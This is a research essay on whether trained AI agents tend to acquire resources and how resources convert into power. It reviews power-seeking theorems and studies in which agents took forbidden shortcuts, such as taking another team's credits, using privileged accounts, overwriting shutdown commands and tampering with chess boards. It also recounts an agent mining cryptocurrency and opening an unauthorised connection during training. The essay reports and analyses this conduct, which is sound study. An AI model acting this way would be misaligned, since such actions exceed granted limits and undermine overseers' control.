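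A designer who uses resources as a proxy for impact needs a version of the second claim, that agents reliably tend to acquire and spend more resources when they pursue goals with larger effects. A 50% chance that an agent seeks power may justify alarm, but it is a poor basis for a measurement. Showing that resources would be useful isn't enough either, because a meter records only what an agent spends. The designer doesn't need the third claim, because they also want to prevent much smaller harms, such as a deleted archive.

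Neither Gallow's model nor Tarsney's establishes such a tendency, and both concern goals chosen at random. One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that training produces.

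## Whether trained AI systems seek resources

Training doesn't produce random goals, and it rarely produces an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left learned policies to future work. Two later papers extend the theory towards learned policies. Researchers have also tested whether AI systems, mostly language models, gather resources that their tasks don't need.

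### Agents that can be redirected

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of perfect optimisation with a weaker condition called retargetability. An agent's decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if a single rearrangement turns every setting that makes the agent favour A into one that makes the agent favour B.

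Suppose the report agent can print its report using the computers it has, or rent more computers and produce either an interactive map or a video. It scores the three products at 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible ways to assign the scores. The table compares three agents. One always picks the product it scores highest. An erratic one picks that product 80% of the time and each of the other two products 10% of the time. A stubborn one prints the report whatever the scores are.

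| Favourite product | Assignments | Perfect agent rents | Erratic agent rents | Stubborn agent rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed report | 2 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Interactive map | 2 | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Video | 2 | 100% | 90% | 0% |

The erratic agent is more likely to rent than to print in four of the six assignments, the same majority as for the perfect agent. If an assignment makes it favour printing, swapping the printed report's score with either the map's or the video's makes it favour renting. Neither swap affects the stubborn agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

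In general, suppose *n* rearrangements each redirect the agent from A to B, always give settings the agent could have had, and never give the same setting twice. Then at least *n* times as many permutations favour B as favour A. In the example, *n* is 2.

Many decision procedures meet this condition, including choosing by expected utility and a simple learning program that tries each action and then sticks with whichever seemed best. An agent that ignores its goals and picks an outcome at random also meets it. In the example, this agent would rent computers two-thirds of the time with no reason to want them. The theorem can therefore predict that agents will tend to gain resources without showing that they do so because resources are useful to them.

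Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. Their example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player collects items from many rooms. An early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no reward for items elsewhere can make it leave. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword.

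The prediction still depends on what the permutations rearrange. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. Permuting the rewards for first moves favours the four fatal ones, while permuting the rewards for later states favours survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful. Their theorem counts permutations as the original did, and Thorstad expects many of his objections to the original to apply to its extensions.

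### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that training does not rule out. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game *CoinRun*, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour therefore fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end, which call for different behaviour only when the coin is somewhere else.

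Suppose the trained agent faces a situation unlike any in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards for situations it never met in training had no effect on its behaviour there, so rearranging them always gives another goal compatible with that behaviour. If a compatible goal makes shutdown best, we can swap the shutdown reward with that of another new situation that the agent could visit repeatedly. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, so after the swap it does better by carrying on.

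With *n* such states to swap with, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals that favour one choice over the other favour avoiding shutdown. For nine states, this is 90%. A state counts only if the agent is patient enough that its discounted visits there add up to more than 1. If the agent would reach the state ten steps after it could have shut down, and could then stay there, its discount factor must exceed about 0.84.

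Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The result depends mostly on the goal being picked at random. If training usually made the agent value stopping on request, the agent would usually stop, however many other goals fitted its behaviour. The last assumption is also hard to meet, because most new tasks for an AI agent have a lot in common with old ones. The proof also requires shutdown to be new, so it doesn't cover an agent whose developers shut it down during training.

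The theorem concerns shutdown, and extending it to resources would require further assumptions. Extra resources would have to let the agent reach more states that it could keep revisiting. The choice to acquire them would also have to be new to the agent, but many agents handle money, files or computing time throughout training.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Neither theorem shows how often real systems acquire resources, and an observation that one did so doesn't show why. Suppose the report agent rents a hundred computers. There are at least four possible explanations:

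- **The prompt asked for it.** The owner wrote "get as much computing power as you can". Removing the sentence should remove the behaviour.
- **The task needed it.** The archive was too large for ten computers. The agent should stop renting more when ten are clearly enough.
- **Training rewarded it.** Agents that rented more computers finished more training tasks and got more reward, so the agent learned to rent them. Versions of the agent from before that training should do it less.
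- **It served as a general means to many goals.** Computers would help the agent with whatever it wanted to achieve. It should then acquire them in pursuit of many unrelated goals, including when the task at hand doesn't need them.

Only the last is direct evidence of instrumental convergence. More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, training might have rewarded renting computers because doing so helped with many different tasks, and the agent could then keep renting them out of habit where they no longer help.

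### What earlier tests measured

Early tests often used games. The 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark scored agents' choices in text-based adventure games for power-seeking and other harmful behaviour. Later studies gave language models computers to work with, but many did not measure resources. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that researchers often measure power-seeking by whether a model evades human control or wins by illegitimate means. In one study it describes, models playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially after being told they could not win by normal play. In another, models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down.

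Researchers also use the term "resource acquisition" for different things. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) applies it to an AI that collaboratively requests information, data or resources to improve a conversation. A chatbot that asks its user for a missing document would qualify, although it gains little it could use for anything else.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that models have acquired resources and set up computing power in tests that prompted or equipped them to do so. These tests show that models have the ability, but the prompt is enough to explain why they used it. The paper also reports that Hopman and colleagues (2026) found little scheming in realistic scenarios, some of which targeted resource acquisition, and that the results were highly sensitive to prompt wording that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative. A follow-up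 to the shutdown studies concluded that ambiguous instructions accounted for much of the apparent resistance.

*Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of AI systems exploiting flaws in their objectives, but no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. It suggests that the systems were probably not sophisticated enough yet. That may be right, but we would also expect a lack of examples if the theory were wrong.

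### Shortcuts in office tasks

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed a test to separate several of these explanations. They gave ten language models seven tasks in simulated computer systems, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned. Two of the shortcuts give the agent resources or access it was not assigned. In one, the agent takes cloud-computing credits from another team, and in the other, it submits a job through an account with higher privileges than its own. The other shortcuts include moving tokens into a restricted reserve so that an audit passes, overriding maintenance controls, and keeping a machine running after its scheduled end.

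Each model attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Automated checks of the system's state detected whether the model had taken the shortcut. After two manual corrections, the total was 86 runs with the shortcut, or 5.1%. The counts in the table are derived from the differences between conditions that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
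|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but the agent is watched | 6 | 2.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical and the agent's existence is at stake | 3 | 1.4% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

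In the office tasks, the agents took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it was useful and only once when it was useless, which suggests that they took it because it helped and not merely because it was available. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) raises the related question of whether an agent on a shared computer system acts on another's resource because it has an incentive to or because the system presents the action as available.

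The largest group, 37 cases, came from the condition in which the official procedure was blocked, so the shortcut was the only way to finish. That explains these cases well but doesn't excuse them, since the shortcut was forbidden. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. The overall rate of 5.1% includes another 18 cases in which the shortcut was permitted. Without the two conditions that permitted it, the rate of rule-breaking is 68 out of 1,260, or 5.4%.

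In one pair of runs, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 each had to cover a shortage of cloud-computing credits and were still 500 short after following the official steps. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could reconcile the accounts later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took exactly the amount it was short, which looks more like meeting a need than building up a reserve.

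An audit of all 86 cases supports the same conclusion, finding a shortcut directed at the task in 83 of them. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 78 it explicitly linked the shortcut to its assignment. The remaining three cases appear to involve no real shortcut, and in two the detector seems to have mistaken reading a file for changing it. AI models did most of this audit, and people have not independently validated their classifications.

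Most models rarely took shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took them in about 17% of runs, for 57 cases together, while the other eight models took them in 2.2% of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs each. A model with a true rate of 1% would still have about an 18% chance of showing none in 168 independent runs, so these results are good evidence of a low rate but can't establish a rate of zero.

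The behaviour also varied widely between tasks, with three of the seven producing 73 of the 86 cases. The task with another team's credits was one of those three, but the task with the privileged account was among the four that produced the other 13. If these models had a strong general tendency to acquire resources, it would probably appear more evenly across tasks, though some shortcuts may have been easier to find or use.

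A small follow-up suggests that agents take fewer shortcuts when they have an acceptable way to stop. On the three tasks with the most cases, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded the models to report obstacles, and also when they gave the models an official way to report them. Stating the specific rule in the prompt had the same effect.

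Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. The agents took shortcuts that were useful for the assigned task, but this doesn't show that they would seek the same resources for many other goals. The tasks were also short, and nothing an agent gained in one task could help it in a later one, so they were unlikely to reveal any tendency to build up reserves for the future.

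### Broader access than the task needs

Need is a weaker explanation for an agent's use of broad access if narrower access is clearly enough. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers three tools with narrow access and three with broad access, and any of the six is sufficient. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also opens emails and files. Human experts and two AI judges checked that the narrow tools were sufficient.

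Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks while a narrow one was still available. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

The models could have reached these rates without seeking more access. An agent that ignored access and picked a tool at random would choose a broad one half the time on its first attempt, and more often over the five turns each task allowed. Only the two small models exceeded 50%, so most of the others avoided broad access to some extent, although many did so unreliably.

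Failures of the narrow tools had a large effect on GPT-5.2's choices. The researchers made these tools fail temporarily with errors unrelated to access, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The third narrow tool would have been enough, but an agent that has just seen two similar tools fail has some reason to doubt it. A mistaken belief that the task needed broader access could therefore explain many of these cases.

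The models' choices also depended on the kind of access offered. LLaMA-3.1-8B took the broad option in about 73% of tasks where that option gave greater authority and 74% where it bypassed a safety check, but in only 28% where it extended the action to more users or systems. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern. An agent gathering resources for later use would presumably also want wider reach, so the models seem mainly to have been removing obstacles to their current task.

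*FORTIS* (2026) also finds that models choose more access than they need under ordinary conditions. Models sometimes assumed that a request about several items required a tool covering all of them, when they could have used a narrow tool several times. They also sometimes took a narrow tool's lack of an optional feature as permission to use a more powerful one. Both look like misjudgements about the task rather than a general desire for access.

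Yang and colleagues found that general safety training didn't reliably teach models to prefer narrow access, but that training them specifically to do so greatly reduced their unnecessary use of broad tools. Models may therefore take too much access because of what training has rewarded or neglected, whether or not that access would help with many goals.

### Whether reinforcement learning strengthens the tendency

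If training rewards instrumental behaviour, comparing versions of a model from different stages of training should reveal it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. The earliest had learned from example answers, and the next had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. The rest came from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to problems a program could check, such as maths and coding.

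Each version responded to the same 76 scenarios from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, and a separate AI model judged whether each response expressed instrumental behaviour. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and three forms of concealment or deception. Hacking and self-copying could give an AI system access or computing power, but none of the categories is specifically about acquiring resources.

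| Version | Responses flagged, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate peaked early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting level, so the training didn't steadily increase the behaviour. Between the first version and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing flagged responses and 3 began to. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for this decline, all between 0.009 and 0.03. Preliminary results for a larger model in the same family also show a drop, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

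The peak is less certain than the final decline. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses from step 200, about the rate expected if their ratings were unrelated. Prompt wording also differed between scenarios, 41 of which used openly harmful language. Alparslan and colleagues estimate that wording explains about 15% of the variation in scores and doesn't account for the drop between the first and last versions.

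This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models more inclined towards instrumental behaviour, but it covers only one model family and only what the models wrote. Money or computers would also do little to help a model earn rewards for correct maths answers. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training narrows a model's behaviour towards rewarded patterns of reasoning, and may not create the open-ended pressure that broader reinforcement learning could.

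### The ROME incident

ROME is a coding agent that learned partly by running programs on computers in Alibaba's cloud. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the agent mined cryptocurrency on processors assigned to its training and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Security alerts first led the developers to suspect an outside attack or a configuration error. They then matched the alert times to the agent's actions and found the same kind of violation in several training runs.

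According to the report, no prompt asked for the mining or the connection, and the tasks didn't require either. If so, the first two explanations are wrong. The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. This is a possible cause, but the account of the incident doesn't say how many runs there were or how often the behaviour occurred, and it doesn't compare the agent with versions from before reinforcement learning.

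Training may have rewarded the mining by accident. When a run succeeds, reinforcement learning can strengthen actions that didn't contribute to the success. The agent may also have reproduced a pattern from the code and text it was trained on. Either could have happened even if the agent had no use for money.

Instrumental convergence is also a possible explanation. Mining turns computing power into money, which is useful for a very wide range of goals. But money helps an agent only if the agent can spend it or expects to be able to, and the report doesn't describe the agent spending the proceeds, keeping them or making plans for them. The incident shows that a trained agent can divert valuable resources without being asked to and with no evident need, but not that the agent did so to serve some further goal.

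Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers responded with tighter restrictions. They also created training tasks with hidden security hazards and examples of how to complete them safely. Comparing how often the agent mined cryptocurrency in unrelated tasks before and after each stage of training would help separate the remaining explanations.

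## How resources convert into power

A resource, such as the cryptocurrency that ROME mined, makes an agent more powerful only if the agent can use it. Even when an agent has money it can spend, its skill and setting affect what it can achieve. Scholars who study people and states have argued for decades about how resources convert into power, and recent tests of AI systems have begun to measure this conversion.

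### Conversion factors

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised the problem as an objection to Rawls. Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) argues that even if everyone wants primary goods, counting the goods each person has is not enough to compare how well off people are. Its example is two people who have the same resources, one of whom is disabled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains that the disabled person is at a double disadvantage. If she uses a wheelchair, she can go only where wheelchairs can go, and she has less money for everything else because she had to buy the wheelchair.

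Sen calls what differs between the two a *conversion factor*, the degree to which someone can turn a resource into something they can do or be. In the usual example, how much mobility a bicycle provides depends on whether its owner can ride (a personal factor), whether local customs allow women to cycle (a social factor) and whether there are decent roads (an environmental factor). For the report agent, the corresponding factors include what it learned in training, which firms accept orders from AI agents and how fast its network connection is.

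Sen also stated the idea formally. As Leßmann summarises it, what a person can achieve depends on a budget set and a set of conversion functions. In simplified notation,

$$Q = \{\, f(x) : x \in X,\; f \in F \,\}$$

where *X* contains everything the agent can afford, *F* contains the ways it can use what it has, and *Q* contains the results within its reach. Suppose the report agent has three datasets and two methods of analysis, and each method produces a different table from each dataset. It can produce six tables. A fourth dataset would raise this to eight. An agent with ten methods would gain ten tables from the same dataset, so the dataset adds five times as much to what it can do.

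### Morriss's warning

The political theorist Peter Morriss argued that reducing power to resources is a "vehicle fallacy", which equates power with whatever an agent would use to exercise it, such as wealth or weapons. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, credits the underlying distinction to the philosopher Anthony Kenny. He also describes the opposite mistake, the "exercise fallacy", which equates power with the visible events in which an agent exercises it, such as winning a vote. Lukes uses the United States in Vietnam to show that military superiority doesn't always amount to power, but he allows that counting resources can give a clue to who has power.

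A designer who judges an agent's power by its bank balance risks confusing power with the resources that produce it (the vehicle fallacy). Using monthly spending instead risks confusing power with its use (the exercise fallacy).

Morriss also distinguished "ability", what an agent can do across a range of normal circumstances, from "ableness", what it can do here and now. If the accident archive is offline tonight, the report agent has the ability to search it but not the ableness. An owner needs to know the agent's ableness to predict what it might do this evening. Ability is the better guide for setting a limit that will last for months, because the archive will come back online.

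Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, disputes that the vehicle fallacy is a fallacy. He argues that resources can measure power if we measure them relative to what others have, since the power of money depends on its distribution. Suppose the report agent bids its whole 500 dollars for the last free computer in the region. It wins if the richest rival bidder has 400 dollars and loses if that bidder has 600. Relative resources are harder to meter, because the owner would need to know the holdings of everyone the agent might compete with, and an electricity bill doesn't include those.

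### Holding and spending

Resource acquisition and resource use affect power in opposite ways. A *stock* is an amount held at one moment, such as a bank balance, and a *flow* is an amount per period, such as a day's spending. For a resource like money,

$$\text{stock at the end} = \text{stock at the start} + \text{amount acquired} - \text{amount used}$$

An agent's stock of resources determines what it could do next. Spending reduces that stock and turns a possible effect into an actual one. Suppose three agents with similar skills each start the day with 500 dollars.

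| What the agent does | Acquired | Used | Held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a grant and waits | 5,000 | 0 | 5,500 |
| Takes on paid work, renting computers to do it | 700 | 300 | 900 |
| Buys advertising for its report | 0 | 450 | 50 |

The more an agent spent during the day, the less it can buy afterwards. Ranking the three agents by resource use alone therefore reverses their order of power, because the most powerful agent used nothing. Use and power can also rise together, as when an agent spends more every month because it earns more every month.

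An agent that can't borrow can spend no more over its lifetime than it started with plus what it acquired. High lifetime spending therefore shows that the agent had the means to spend that much, but an agent that spent little may also have had large resources. An owner who wants to limit an agent's power needs to limit the resources it holds as well as what it spends.

The equation doesn't hold for some resources. The report agent can use its login repeatedly without using it up, and the login never appears on a bill. Its prepaid machine-hours expire at midnight whether or not it uses them. Spending money on a better search program reduces the agent's balance but may increase its power.

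Power can even produce results without any spending. Lukes calls this inactive power and gives the example of journalists under authoritarian regimes who censor themselves because they anticipate how the regime would react. He argues that an agent's power is greater if it can get what it wants without acting. Similarly, if rivals stop bidding for computers because they know that one agent can outbid them, that agent's large reserve lowers its resource use by letting it spend less on the computers.

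### Gross and net resources of states

Political scientists have tried to measure the power of states by their resources. Wars can test these measures, but it is easy to explain away a wrong prediction. After the United States lost in Vietnam, some scholars said that it had the necessary strength but lacked the will to use it, which they called a conversion failure. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, objects that one can reinterpret any outcome this way afterwards, so the explanation can never be proved wrong. A useful measure has to predict outcomes without relying on knowledge of them.

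The most widely used measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It averages a country's shares of the world total for six quantities: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a country with a score of 1 would account for the entire world total of all six (*The Balance of Power and War*).

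CINC counts energy consumption, a form of resource use, as power. If a country's share of world energy consumption rises from 4% to 10% and its other five shares stay the same, its score rises by one percentage point, whether the energy ran factories or heated badly insulated buildings.

In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley (2018) argues that such gross measures are misleading because they count costs as achievements. A country could raise its CINC score substantially by making enemies and then building a huge, fuel-intensive army to fight them. He proposes measuring net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities. Compiling balance sheets for every country over many decades would take enormous work, so he uses a proxy, gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by GDP per person. *The Balance of Power and War* describes another net measure, surplus domestic product, which is GDP minus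 the minimum spending needed to keep the population alive.

The two net measures can differ greatly. Suppose country A has a billion people who each produce 2,000 dollars a year, and country B has 50 million who each produce 40,000, so both have a GDP of 2 trillion dollars. If subsistence costs 700 dollars per person, their shares of the combined total are as follows.

| Measure | Country A | Country B |
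|---|---|---|
| GDP | 50% | 50% |
| Surplus domestic product | 40% | 60% |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per person | 5% | 95% |

GDP gives no reason to expect either country to win a war. Surplus domestic product slightly favours B, and Beckley's proxy strongly favours it.

Beckley tested his proxy on past wars. According to thirdwave's *The Power of Nations Code* (2021), a blogger's attempt to reproduce the test, Beckley turned each measure into a fraction between 0 and 1 comparing the two sides. He then used a regression to see how well each fraction predicted whether the side that started the war won. Beckley reports that net resources predicted the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures did.

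This is good evidence that gross resources leave out something important, but weaker evidence that the missing part is costs. GDP per person also reflects how skilfully a country uses its resources. In earlier work, Beckley (2010) examined why some states turn the same resources into more fighting power than others. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) summarises his answer as economic development, which brings better technology, infrastructure and education. Once he held GDP per person constant, democracy, Western culture and other non-material factors did not explain differences in military power. His proxy may therefore work because it includes how well a country converts resources into power, and a regression on who won can't easily separate that skill from lower costs.

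The ability to win wars is only one kind of power. Guzzini discusses whether resources are *fungible*, meaning that one can freely replace another, as one banknote can replace another. Nuclear weapons may do little to change another state's monetary policy. A threat with a gun gives no power over someone who wants to die. Using a single score for national power means assuming that such differences don't matter much.

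The resources that confer power also change over time. In *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*, Tellis and colleagues (2000) start by suspecting that technology has transformed the traditional bases of national power, which would make older indices outdated. Steel output, for example, may have been a better guide to military strength when armies depended more on steel than on electronics.

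### More tokens, more success

AI systems allow a cleaner test than wars do, because researchers can give the same model the same task again with a different budget. They usually measure the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads or writes. Each token takes computing power, so limiting tokens limits inference, the computing that a trained model does when it runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested models on a suite of cybersecurity tasks with different token budgets. Success rates rose steadily as the budget grew. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

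AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, up to 100 million tokens to attack simulated computer networks and found that the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

For a given model, more tokens bring more power, but the increase is much less than proportional. Ten times the tokens brought only about a 25% improvement, which fits the diminishing marginal value of extra search time. But a cap can still put some tasks completely out of reach. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a human expert would need for the same task, so a token limit roughly limits the length of job the model can finish.

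However, some models accomplish much more than others on the same token budget. AISI also measures the length of cybersecurity task that models can complete with 80% reliability, giving each model 2.5 million tokens. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded the trend set by earlier models and succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in the suite, which would take a human expert up to 12 hours.

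Skill also affects how much a larger budget helps. AISI found that newer models kept improving at high budgets, where older ones gained less. The security firm Irregular also found substantial gains from larger budgets, using a similar approach that limited a model's turns instead of its tokens. The effect of skill is similar in the datasets example, where each new dataset was worth more to the agent with more methods. If two agents both receive ten times as many tokens, the gap between them may widen.

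The simulated networks in AISI's tests lacked some security features, which made them easier targets than many real networks. The same model with the same 100 million tokens would probably achieve less against a well-defended company.

### A fixed limit on computing power

Part of an AI agent's skill comes from training compute, the computing power its developers used to create the model. Measurements of the agent's own resource use don't include this compute. The report agent could switch to a model that took ten times as much compute to train and still be billed for the same number of machine-hours.

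Training compute isn't a reliable measure of a model's skill. In September 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the later and stronger model. This shows that better methods can outweigh a reduction in training compute, though one case doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

Researchers call such improvements algorithmic progress. They usually measure it by how quickly the amount of computing needed for a given level of performance falls. Estimates of the rate vary widely, as Ho and colleagues showed in December 2025. The uncertainty matters because the gains compound. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed limit *C* allows after *t* years what a limit of

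$$C \times g^t$$

would have allowed at the start. The table shows the multiple for two possible rates.

| Years since the owner set the limit | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |

Suppose the report agent's owner limits it to ten rented computers for two years while upgrading the model and its software. By the end, the agent could do what would once have taken 90 computers at the lower rate, or 360 at the higher rate. To keep the agent's capacity constant, the owner would have to cut the limit to about one computer at the lower rate and less than a third of a computer at the higher rate. If the limit stayed fixed, the agent's capacity would double about every seven and a half months at the lower rate and about every four and a half months at the higher rate.

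These figures could overstate the change. Estimates of algorithmic progress mostly concern training, and the computing needed to run a model may fall at a different rate. Nine times as much effective computing also doesn't mean nine times as much power. If better efficiency had the same effect as a larger token budget, two years of progress at the lower rate would be equivalent to slightly less than the tenfold budget increase that improved AISI's software engineering results by about 25%. The improvement could be larger if new methods let a model do things it couldn't have done before with any number of tokens.

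Dowding's point about relative resources applies here too. An efficiency gain shared by everyone bidding for the last computer doesn't improve the agent's chance of getting it, but the agent benefits fully from the same gain if it wants to break into an old archive whose security nobody has updated.

### When resources rank agents by power

Suppose two agents work in the same setting and use the same kind of resource. Let *r* be the amount each holds and *e* its efficiency, and assume that what each can do rises with *e* multiplied by *r*. Agent A is then more powerful than agent B if

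$$\frac{r_A}{r_B} > \frac{e_B}{e_A}$$

If agents A and B are copies of one model with the same tools, they use resources equally efficiently, so whichever has more resources is more powerful. If B uses methods a year newer than A's and efficiency triples each year, A needs more than three times B's resources to be more powerful.

Suppose agent A has ten times agent B's computing power, but B's methods are two years newer. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, B's methods are nine times as efficient, so A is still ahead. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, B's methods are 36 times as efficient, and A is well behind. Someone who knew exactly how much computing power each agent had still couldn't say which was more powerful without a better estimate of algorithmic progress.

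The same condition applies to one agent at different times. The report agent's skill and surroundings hardly change over an evening, so if its balance doubles in that time, it has almost certainly become more powerful. Over two years, they could change so much that its power grows several times over even though its balance falls by half.

Comparing agents' resources also requires that the resources can replace one another. Ten more computers can't replace a login, and Lukes compares power over a single issue to money that can buy only one thing. He adds that comparing agents' overall power always requires judging which outcomes matter most. A judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who can choose among a wider range of lesser sentences. Similarly, an agent that can delete the town's only accident records may be more powerful than one with a hundred computers and no login.

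Sen allowed a similar exception for people in the same lecture, saying that an index of primary goods might be quite a good measure of advantage if people were basically very similar. Unlike people, copies of an AI model can be that similar. A company that runs a thousand copies of one model on similar tasks for a week can reasonably treat the copies with the largest budgets as the most powerful. Once it upgrades some of them, it can no longer compare the old copies with the new ones by budget alone.

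## From one agent's power to effects on others

An agent can become much more powerful without affecting anyone. Suppose the report agent's owner gives it a second login, to an archive of weather records that any number of people can read at once. Even if the agent never uses the login, it can now produce many more kinds of report, and its access doesn't reduce what anyone else can do.

### Power that costs nobody anything

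Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any order with certainty, which is absolute power in Tarsney's sense, and no one's power reduces anyone else's.

Each friend's power depends on how the others would behave. Suppose one of them turns stubborn and will accept only mushrooms and green peppers. The rest can no longer order anything else, although the stubborn friend has gained no power and the pizza is the same as before. An agent can therefore reduce what others can achieve just by changing its dispositions, and a measure of the agent's own abilities wouldn't show this.

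Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. For example, if one friend wants anchovies and another is determined to prevent that, the first can get them only if the second lacks the power to stop it. He leaves open when an agent would have a convergent reason to disempower others.

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, as when two people divide a fixed pot of money. In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same payoff. The essay *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof that POWER, which is how well an agent could do on average across many goals, is scarce in constant-sum games, and a partial result that it isn't scarce in common-payoff games. Most real situations fall between these extremes, and for them the essay offers only a hypothesis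 that scarcity depends on how well the players' goals align.

### Ten units to share

A small model shows how much one side's gain can reduce the other's power. Suppose *w* units of a resource give their holder power *w*/(*w* + 1), as *w* publishing formats did under random rewards. An agent and a human split ten units, which are rival, so neither can use what the other holds.

| Agent's units | Human's units | Agent's power | Human's power |
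|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

When the agent goes from two units to six, its power rises from 0.67 to 0.86 and the human's falls from 0.89 to 0.80. The agent gains about twice as much power as the human loses, because each extra unit adds less power than the one before. The next three units raise the agent's power by only 0.04 but cut the human's by 0.30.

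A person with *w* units who loses one of them loses this much power:

$$\frac{w}{w+1} - \frac{w-1}{w} = \frac{1}{w(w+1)}$$

Taking one unit from someone with eight lowers their power by 1/72, or about 0.014. Taking one unit from someone with two lowers their power by 1/6, from 0.67 to 0.50. This does twelve times as much harm to the person with two, but anyone who monitors only the agent's holdings sees the same increase in both cases.

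If the agent produces four new units instead of taking them, its power still rises to 0.86, but the human keeps all eight units and a power of 0.89. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that the prospect of building industry beyond Earth could give an AI less reason to fight people for control of the planet. At first, the AI would have reason to cooperate, because it would depend on Earth's factories. The argument is qualitative, and Potapov doesn't claim that the incentive to seek power would disappear. How the agent produces the new units also matters. If production ruins one of the human's eight units, the human's power falls to 0.875.

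Taking a scarce, rival resource affects other people even if the agent never uses it. If the agent takes four of the human's units and leaves them idle, the human still can't use them. Four newly produced units that stay idle affect nobody unless people react to them.

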